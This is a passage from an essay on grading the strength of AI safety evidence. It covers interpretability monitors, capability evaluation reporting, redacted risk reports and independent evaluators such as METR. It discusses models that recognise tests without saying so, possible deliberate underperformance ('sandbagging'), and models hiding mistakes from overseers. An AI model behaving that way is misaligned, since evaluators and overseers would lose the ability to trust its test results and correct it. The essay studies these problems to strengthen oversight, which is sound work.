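Both claims could start at "high", because Eftekharizadeh controlled what the expert said and compared prompts that were otherwise identical. The claim that the information is present loses one level until another team confirms it with different wording. The claim that the explanation depends on that information loses two levels because the scrambled pattern produced most of the effect, and a third because the results differ between models. A different grader might take off fewer levels, but would have to explain why the failed control matters less.

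A useful next experiment would make the real and control edits equally large, which would remove the doubt about Llama-3.2-1B, the only model that passed. A developer who wanted to rely on a model's explanations in a safety case would need evidence that raises the grade in the right-hand column, and more evidence for the left-hand column wouldn't help.

### What developers rely on their tools for

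Some leading interpretability teams have become less concerned with proving that they have found the true mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's team, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to solve practical safety problems directly and judges progress by measured results.

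Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if the tool has found something that also holds outside that task. For instance, probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed on data unlike their training data. This objection is a good reason to limit the scope of a claim, but it doesn't refute the pragmatic view, because a monitor can detect bad behaviour from association alone, as long as the association holds where the developer uses the monitor.

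Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change and now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning could miss more. Another reason is the recent run of incidents in which models attacked real systems, since investigators need to know why the models did so.

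Tools that translate activations into text have proved especially practical. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that uses two copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are true or readable, so the two copies could settle on wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a person.

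In tests, the descriptions still became more informative as training went on. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with independent methods. Those checks matter for the grade because a description alone, like a readout that shows a model recognising a test, is evidence only of association. When cheema complained that Anthropic hadn't estimated how evaluation awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, the missing evidence was from the intervention rung.

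Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The evidence supports roughly that limited role. An alarm gives investigators something specific to check by other means, but the absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, since the model may have no hidden aims or the translation may have missed them. Before citing the absence of alarms in a safety case, a developer would need to show that the monitor catches hidden aims when they exist.

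## Evaluation results as graded evidence

A failed capability test is as hard to interpret as a monitor that raises no alarm. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have failed to bring it out. A reader who knows only that Model A solved 3 of 60 hacking tasks can't tell which, and needs several more details:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | A later version may have skills that the tested one lacked |
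| Effort to draw out the ability | Poor prompts or a small token limit can hide a skill |
| Scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts) | The same model can do much better with one scaffold than with another |
| Sample | With few tasks, luck can move the score a long way |
| Grader | A wrong answer key changes the score of a model that hasn't changed |
| Comparison group | A score of 5% means little until the reader knows what people score |
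| Threshold | Somebody has to decide, preferably beforehand, which score would be worrying |

Missing details have misled readers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives two examples. LLaMA 65B, an early open model, scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the same exam-style test because the two groups used different evaluation software. Official records listed a score of zero for another model, Pythia, on a reasoning test because its answers were blank. When Batzner and colleagues ran the model themselves, it produced answers and scored slightly above zero.

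### Four reporting schemes

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, though at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. Every Eval Ever is a database whose records share a format, with blocks for the source, model, settings, scores and, optionally, answers to individual questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group representing nine countries and the European Union, published the newest scheme, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It is a guide for outside evaluators.

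| Detail | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Every Eval Ever | NIST draft | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Exact version, active safeguards | Model name, platform, settings such as temperature | Test settings | Version, provider, safeguards, all settings |
| Effort to draw out ability | Techniques, in detail | Settings only | A principle of test design | Every setting tried, including discarded ones |
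| Scaffold | No separate criterion | Tools and test environment | Covered | Left to other guides |
| Sample | Number of questions and runs | Number of samples | Attempts per question, statistical uncertainty | Enough questions for the purpose, multiple attempts |
| Grader | Method, and any check against people or another grader | Scoring rule | Debugging of the test | Check against people on a sample |
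| Comparison group | Human scores, or a reason for having none | Other results in the database | Comparability between models | Human or AI scores, depending on the purpose |
| Threshold | Results that would rule a danger in or out | Range and direction of the score | Clear objectives, qualified claims | Interpretation is out of scope |

The entries for the draft come partly from Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which goes through the draft's practices in order.

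Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because strict requirements would exclude most existing results, so a valid record can omit most of what a grader needs. STREAM's criteria call for much more, including what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. But STREAM covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test could meet every criterion.

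### How much developers report

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checks three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

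Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, so each company could improve by copying the others. No report met the other seven. For example, none included a sample question, a full account of how evaluators drew out the model's ability, or a description of a result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The researchers picked the three reports for their unusual detail, and all three came out before STREAM. The audit therefore shows how good the best reporting was in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about current practice.

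A much larger audit, *Evaluation Cards*, covers about 102,000 public results. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output tokens was missing from 95.6%. Both the developer and an outsider had supplied results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers reported none.

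These figures probably understate how much developers disclose. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and volunteers, and a system card may include a setting that no one copied into the database. Software searching the database for evidence would still miss that setting.

System cards can also be vague about what a result is meant to establish. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues extracted 74 claims from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and inferred 22 safety requirements behind them (*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*). Twenty-nine of the claims concerned biological and chemical abilities, and only one concerned fairness. One requirement, about users' emotional dependence on the model, rested on a plan for future research, which no test result could confirm or refute.

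### Applying GRADE's five domains

GRADE's five reasons for lowering a grade all have counterparts in recent evaluations.

**Risk of bias.** Evaluation awareness can bias a test by changing how the model behaves, and may have done so in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. The network's guide says evaluators should report any awareness a model expresses, and adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

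Faulty scoring is another source of bias. The Princeton researchers found wrong answers in the key for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that was confident and correct could be marked wrong and look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own success. The errors distorted this measure more than accuracy, so anyone grading the evidence should grade it separately for each measure, as GRADE does for each medical outcome.

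**Indirectness.** Written questions about laboratory work stand in for the work, and their format can affect the scores. OpenAI's report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. When the test's makers later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement, although the two versions had slightly different questions. OpenAI replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions in a different test to make it more realistic.

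Small tests give imprecise scores. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons. If a model got about half the questions right, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 17 percentage points either side of its score. A test of that size could easily miss a gap like the one between o3 and o1.

Keeping the tasks for tuning prompts separate from the tasks for the final result is good practice, but it can make this problem worse. The network's guide recommends the separation and suggests reserving 20–30% of tasks for the final result as a starting point. For Model A, that would leave 12 to 18 of the 60 tasks. If the final set had 15 tasks and the model failed all of them, its true success rate could still be as high as 18%. The guide adds that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage, so the better solution is to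 write more tasks.

**Inconsistency.** Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. Scores also often differ between organisations. *Evaluation Cards* found 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, and in 94 the scores differed by more than its 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for chance, so some of these differences may be random.

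**Selective reporting.** STREAM's developers cite research from 2025 which found that companies had tested several variants of a model to overfit on particular benchmarks. There, the companies wanted high scores. On a danger test, a developer might want a low one. Suppose a model solves 8% of hacking tasks on average. In one run of 60 tasks, it has about a 28% chance of solving 3 or fewer. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to:

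1 − (1 − 0.28)⁵ ≈ 0.81

Registering the number of runs in advance would expose this, as trial registration did for antidepressants.

### Where the mapping fails

GRADE's starting levels don't suit capability tests. A test of Model A has no randomised groups, so under GRADE's usual rule it would start at low certainty, and one or two problems would put almost every evaluation at very low. Randomisation guards against confounding when researchers estimate a treatment's effect, which a capability test doesn't do. It makes more sense to start a direct, well-controlled measurement at high certainty and lower its rating for anything that could have gone wrong.

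Disagreement between studies also means something different in capability evaluations than in medicine. When trials of a drug disagree, doctors become less sure of its average effect. But if a model fails with four scaffolds and succeeds with a fifth, the success establishes that it has the ability. The best result matters more than the average because an attacker will use the best scaffold available.

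Confidence intervals are also less informative, because they show how much a score might vary if evaluators drew more tasks of the same kind, and nobody draws practice tasks at random from all possible attacks. A thousand similar tasks would give a narrow interval but could still leave out the type of attack that matters.

GRADE's dose-response criterion for raising a grade may transfer better, because evaluators can raise the token limit step by step. If Model A's score stays at 5% from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the limit probably isn't causing the low score. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, that is a reason to distrust any claim about what the model can't do.

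### Why "cannot" is harder to support than "can"

Evaluators need only one genuine success to show that a model can find a serious vulnerability, but they would have to rule out every method somebody might try to show that it cannot. An apparent success can be misleading, since models sometimes find the answer online or in a file that evaluators left behind, but a reviewer can check it by reading the transcript. Reviewers cannot use transcripts to confirm that untried methods would have failed.

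By the same 3/n rule as in a random audit, 300 failed attacks in a row show only that the success rate is probably below about 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should state and defend the assumptions that connect a failed test to a claim of safety. They list three for existing models and consider whether developers could justify them:

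| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps, with help from experts | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the practice task would also fail the dangerous one | Perhaps, if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how |
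| Evaluators drew out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps, if they have better access to the model than attackers have | Unclear how, since a model may underperform on purpose |

The second assumption holds only if the dangerous task requires the skill that the practice task tests. A model that can't solve Model A's puzzles might still steal passwords by writing convincing emails. The third assumption is easier to defend when evaluators can retrain the model and attackers can't, but evaluators lose that advantage once a developer publishes the model's weights.

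Predictions about future models require seven more assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability for evaluators to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to establish this at present, because nobody can predict whether there will be a gap or how long it will be.

They want regulators to have outside experts review the assumptions, and to stop development if a model looks dangerous or a justification is inadequate. They think developers can't yet justify several assumptions about autonomous models, so this rule could stop work on a model that had passed every test. People who think the danger is small will find that excessive. But the argument for declaring assumptions doesn't depend on this rule. A regulator could require the declarations and grade the support for each assumption, which would be more informative than accepting or rejecting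 them all together.

### Can anyone reconstruct what happened?

A list of settings doesn't show what happened in a particular run. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a score for whether the log of a test contains enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on. It covers eight properties:

- what the agent did
- what it had permission to do
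- what the monitor saw
- which policy applied
- who or what was responsible
- whether someone could rerun the decision under changed conditions
- whether the evidence is enough for the specific claim
- whether the log would reveal evaluation awareness

Each property's score is the share of its required items that the log contains. The headline score is the lowest score among the properties the claim needs. Suppose a claim needs three properties, which score 1, 1 and 0. The headline score is 0 rather than the average of 0.67, because detail about the agent's actions can't replace a missing record of what the monitor saw.

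Solozobov has not yet measured these eight properties. The published results come from a simpler checklist of twelve fields, each worth 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, with the average as the score:

| Log | Score |
|---|---|
| Public log of a coding agent | 0.458 |
| Public log of a web-research agent, with a grader's verdict | 0.458 |
| Log from AISI's Inspect software, using a mock model | 0.667 |
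| Artificial log that Solozobov built as a well-documented example | 0.833 |

None of the four contained enough information to rerun a decision under changed conditions. The two public logs had the same score but different gaps, so a reader would need the list of gaps as well as the score. The coding log didn't identify a grader or monitor, and the other had an incomplete record of messages and tool calls.

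The scores are also somewhat generous because the person or software doing the scoring fills in two of the twelve fields, which describe the purpose and limits of the assessment. Without those two, the coding log scores 0.35, with one complete field and five partial ones out of ten.

Solozobov also built two artificial logs of the same customer-service exchange. The software blocked the sparse one, which scored 0.542, and passed the detailed one, which scored 0.667. This confirms that the software follows its rules, but not that claims with better logs are more often true. Four logs also can't show how common poor logging is in safety evaluations. The people who shared the two public logs had never offered them as safety evidence.

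As Solozobov acknowledges, a claim can be easy to reconstruct and still be false. The complete log of Model A's blocked connections, for example, could earn a high score. A grader could reasonably lower a grade for a poor log, but shouldn't raise one for a complete log.

### One negative result, graded three times

Here is the earlier record for Model A with the details that a grader would need. All of them are invented:

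| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The March version of Model A, without safeguards, cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding software vulnerabilities |
| Result | 3 of 60 tasks solved (5%, interval 1% to 14%) |
| Comparison | Apprentices solved 24 of the same 60 tasks (40%) |
| Threshold | 30%, which the developer chose before the test |
| Effort | One scaffold, tuned on separate tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt |
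| Grader | Software that checks for the exact hidden string |
| Assumptions | The tasks resemble real attacks; a larger budget would not lift the score above 30%; the model tried to succeed |
| Origin | The developer's staff ran the test, and nobody outside has seen the logs |

A grader might reason as follows:

| Domain | Judgement | Grade so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Direct measurement against a fixed threshold | High |
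| Risk of bias | Small token limit and no outside check | Moderate |
| Indirectness | The tasks stand in for real attacks, and no non-expert took part | Low |
| Imprecision | The whole interval is below 30% | Low |
| Inconsistency | Impossible to judge with one scaffold | Low |
| Selective reporting | No sign of unreported runs | Low |

The developer could get a better grade by claiming less. The evaluation directly tests the claim that this version solves fewer than 30% of such tasks with 2.5 million tokens, and the token limit is part of the claim. This narrower claim might deserve a moderate grade until an outsider checks the logs, but it would contribute less to a safety case, which has to address real attacks.

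Suppose the developer releases an April version with further training. The March test still supports the claim about the March version equally well, so that grade stays at low. The April version needs its own record. Until someone tests it, the only evidence comes from a different model, which adds another level of indirectness and makes the grade very low.

A reviewer then reads the March transcripts and finds that in 20 of the 57 failed attempts, the model mentioned that it was probably in a test. This doesn't prove that it held back, since a model might try harder when it knows somebody is watching. The reviewer can still check whether the conclusion would survive the worst case, in which the model could have solved all 20:

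(3 + 20) / 60 ≈ 38%

That is above the 30% threshold, so the grader lowers the March claim another level for risk of bias, to very low. If the model had mentioned a test in only 5 failed attempts, the worst case would have been 8 of 60, or 13%, and the grade might have stayed at low. The model could still have recognised other tests without saying so.

To recover the lost level, the developer could repeat the test with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed, for instance by editing its activations. If the model still solved only 3 or 4 tasks, it would be less likely that it had held back in the first test. But the edit might damage the model's hacking skills, so the developer would need to show that the edited model can still solve similar problems that it has no reason to fail on purpose.

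## How graded claims could serve outside oversight

An outside grader needs the developer's permission to read Model A's transcripts, and so does anyone who wants to check the grade afterwards. The terms of that permission affect how much a grade can mean to people who never see the evidence.

### Who may see, redact and publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed its Risk Reports, access similar to an employee's. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help attackers, so evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can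 require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also notes. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

These terms are new. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a METR review written under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or blocked its publication, but did neither.

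OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. Governments also check developers' claims, through their own testing institutes and through reporting duties:

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who may redact | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, new terms | Six METR staff | Anthropic, but METR may disclose that it did | METR |
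| METR at Anthropic, old terms | METR, which read an internal report | Anthropic | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope | OpenAI, which can also request a delay | The assessors |
| AISI | AISI staff, when a developer submits a model | Depends on private agreements | Depends on private agreements |
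| California's SB 53 | State officials, who receive summaries | The developer, in what it publishes | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office, which receives full reports | The developer, in the public summary | The developer |

Government testing still depends heavily on developers' goodwill. On 3 December, a British minister said in answer to a parliamentary question that AISI continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Yet Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. Both accounts can be true if AISI tests only the models developers choose to submit.

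The legal duties are firmer, but they mostly concern reports. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require developers to hire any. A developer that redacts a published document has to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The EU code, which developers sign voluntarily as a way to comply with the AI Act, goes further and calls for outside evaluation in many cases. It also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

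### A finding without most of its evidence

The new terms had their first big test in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

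METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR used its right to disclose this and added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This is the worst kind of evidence to withhold, because readers would want to interpret it for themselves.

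A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused by letter on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. On the same day the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason for withholding material from the public doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. That seems right for the reason Anthropic gave, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

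Redaction can also change how certain a claim looks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

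GRADE's thresholds were meant to solve this problem. If the interval around an estimate of 1.97 extends above 2, the claim "less than 2" loses at least one level for imprecision, while the claim "between 1.5 and 2.5" might lose none. A record with fields for the threshold and the interval would have made the doubt hard to leave out by accident. The doubt also mattered to METR's verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

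### Evidence first, or claims first?

Six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that the debate about auditing AI companies had started in the wrong place. She is concerned with loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human control altogether. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To keep this risk acceptably low for long, the industry will probably need shared technical standards that somebody enforces, including internationally.
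2. Nobody can set such standards without a common understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it, and how well that works.
3. No such understanding exists. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.
4. Companies' claims about these matters are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. No company's public claims even cover all the important questions.
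5. The greatest need is therefore for more and better evidence. Companies should publish it, and outside investigators should produce it by forming hypotheses and finding creative ways to test them.
6. Investigators should publish as much of that evidence as they can. Rival companies learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, outside scientists have less to gain from moving fast, and readers can't judge an evaluator who publishes only a verdict.

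Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't want them to have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Her example of good practice is METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. She works at METR, so she is in effect recommending the kind of work it does, although she writes in a personal capacity.

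The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. METR could check "not yet by a factor of 2" against a figure of 1.97, and it found that Anthropic had misreported its survey of 16 staff. Both claims were precise enough to test, and testing them was useful, but they concern the speed of research. Anthropic's claim that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" is much closer to what Cotra has in mind, and it's hard to think of an observation that would refute it.

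Supporters of structured claims see vagueness as a reason for more structure. *Safety Cases* (2024) criticizes earlier proposals for asking only for evidence "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability", which leaves open what the evaluations assume and how other evidence fits in. A developer that has to write down each step of its argument can't avoid these questions as easily, just as whoever wrote the STX1B claim had to choose between cause and correlation.

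Developers also have an incentive to stay vague. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a vague statement is harder to prove false. If the law required each claim to have a scope and a threshold, developers would lose some of that protection. They might respond by making fewer claims.

A structured argument for safety can become a search for supporting evidence, as the Nimrod safety case showed. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* favours a public report that collects the evidence on current and near-future risk and discusses the biggest problems with a company's practices. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quoted the worry that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. The commenter doubted that renaming the document would make researchers write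 more about extreme dangers, though neither side offered experimental evidence.

Although the two positions differ on order, both require claims that can be tested. Cotra wants investigators to "operationalise" their hypotheses, which means turning them into statements precise enough to test, as structured claims are. The main disagreement is about who picks the claims. In a safety case, the developer picks them and outsiders look for flaws, whereas in an investigation outsiders can pick a question that the developer would rather not raise.

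An investigator could write an evidence unit for the claim "Model A sometimes hides its mistakes from its overseers", attach evidence for and against it, and publish it without a safety case. There are no settled methods for grading claims about loss of control, so most of these claims would get low or provisional grades for some time, but the fields for evidence and origin would be useful immediately.

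### Grading what readers can't see

Evaluators already mark some of the evidence they can't publish. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them. It also tried to indicate which of its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. For the February Risk Report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the report's public version.

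METR did this in prose. In a record, each of these things could have its own field, and software could then count how many claims in a safety case rely on evidence that the public can't see. Suppose an outside evaluator reads all the logs from the test of Model A and supports the narrow version of the claim:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The March version solves fewer than 30% of such tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt |
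| Public evidence | 3 of 60 tasks solved, the settings, and the score of human apprentices |
| Withheld evidence | Full logs, whose hash the evaluator received on the day of the test |
| Reason for withholding | The logs contain working methods of attack |
| Seen by | One named evaluator, who read all 60 transcripts |
| Direction of the withheld evidence | Supports the claim |
| Grade from the public evidence | Moderate |
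| Grade from all the evidence | High, according to the evaluator |

The gap between the two grades shows how much a reader must take on trust. If a safety case contained 20 claims graded "high" and 15 of them fell to "low" without the withheld evidence, the public would know that it was relying mostly on the evaluator. The direction field guards against a developer publishing only the favourable evidence.

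California requires developers to keep originals for five years. The hash would also make this rule more useful, because a regulator could tell whether a developer had kept the right document.

The reason for withholding information also matters. Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible combined with "selective disclosure", according to a summary by AISI. Evaluators would explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold details such as datasets on weapons or ways round a model's safeguards. Publishing those details could help attackers, or spoil the test if the answers got into training data. Commercial secrecy is a different reason, though Anthropic's explanation in November partly combined the two, since information that speeds up a competitor might also increase the risk. A machine-readable field with a fixed list of reasons would make developers choose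 one or more, and outsiders could see which they used most.

This scheme doesn't work for some redactions. METR found a few of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what METR had agreed to keep confidential. For these, a record could show little more than that something is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

How much should a reader trust a grade based on hidden evidence? Suppose an honest evaluator supports 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Its support then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 9. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the evaluator is too close to the developer and would support any claim:

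- **Support if the claim is true:** (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.92
- **Support if the claim is false:** (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.28

The multiplier falls to 0.92 / 0.28, or about 3.3. A reader who began with even odds would end up 77% sure instead of 90%. A modest doubt about independence removes much of the value of the evaluator's opinion, however careful the evaluator really is. Publishing the evidence makes this doubt matter less, because readers can then judge the claim for themselves.

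*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide:

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on the company's information, and conclusions mainly about particular systems | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
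| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough checking to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's new access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. An assurance level describes the audit, not the claim, much as ClinVar's stars are separate from a variant's class. A very thorough audit could find that a claim has almost no support. A record therefore needs both an assurance level and a certainty grade, and a developer that advertised only the level could mislead readers.

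Under the proposal, auditors would also state the conditions under which their findings remain valid, and the findings would lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Auditors would monitor fast-changing systems continuously, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and periodically reassess things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. The public might get a redacted report while boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full one. Anthropic and the Commons committee might have avoided their dispute by agreeing on such an arrangement beforehand. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for such audits.

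### Who chooses and pays the grader

Anthropic chooses who checks it, as do the factories in Gujarat and the companies that buy credit ratings, but it doesn't pay METR. According to its website, METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give it significant free use of their models.

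Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. An evaluator that offends a developer may lose the access it needs to do this kind of work. METR is unusually open about the effect. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes a pilot with several companies, METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good relationships influenced the process. It offered companies a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

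Each of these choices is understandable, but together they would skew published findings favourably. If a company with worrying results can withdraw from an assessment without anyone knowing, the remaining reports will make the industry look safer than it is. A grader should treat this as publication bias. A public register of every assessment that an evaluator starts would help, as trial registration did in medicine.

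In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the legal journal Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Brookings asks how to make sure that evaluators produce useful results once they have access. In comments reported by EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

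*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues more harshly that evaluators are not independent of AI companies, despite saying they are, and that their work moves the burden of proof away from the companies. The second complaint has some force, because if a model counts as safe until an evaluator shows otherwise, a small nonprofit has to find the danger before the release date. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims, add independent methods and supply expertise. An assessor brought in to confirm a claim may find it awkward to reject it.

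A grading scheme could put the burden of proof back on the developer by starting every safety claim at "unsupported" and requiring the developer to supply the evidence to raise it. If an evaluator ran out of time, the grade would then stay where it was, whereas a scheme that presumed claims were supported until refuted would leave the model looking safe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several safeguards on graders. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new role. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. An existing standard, AEF-1, covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency.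 METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

None of these measures settles who can dismiss the grader. As long as access is voluntary, a developer can do so by not renewing the arrangement. A law could guarantee access for a fixed term, or let a regulator assign evaluators at random from an accredited list, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder here because few organisations have the necessary skills, and each assignment exposes a company's secrets to another group.

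### Do graded findings change decisions?

Medicine has some experimental evidence that graded summaries help readers. A summary-of-findings table lists the main outcomes of a systematic review, with the size of each effect and its GRADE level. Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010), in *Summary-of-findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval of key information*, ran two small randomised trials. In one of them, 33 people received a Cochrane review with or without such a table and answered questions about the results:

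| | With the table | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first question correctly | 93% | 44% |
| Answered the second question correctly | 87% | 11% |
| Average time to find key information | 90 seconds | 4 minutes |

These are large differences, even for such a small trial. But the table contained both the numbers and the grades, so the trial can't show that the grades helped. It also measured whether people understood the evidence, not whether they made better decisions with it. The Irish guideline panels often made strong recommendations despite seeing low grades.

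For AI, the most relevant evidence concerns whether anyone acts on outside findings at all. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, searched 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding might point to a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks, and then looked for a response:

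| Type of response | Findings | With a documented response |
|---|---|---|
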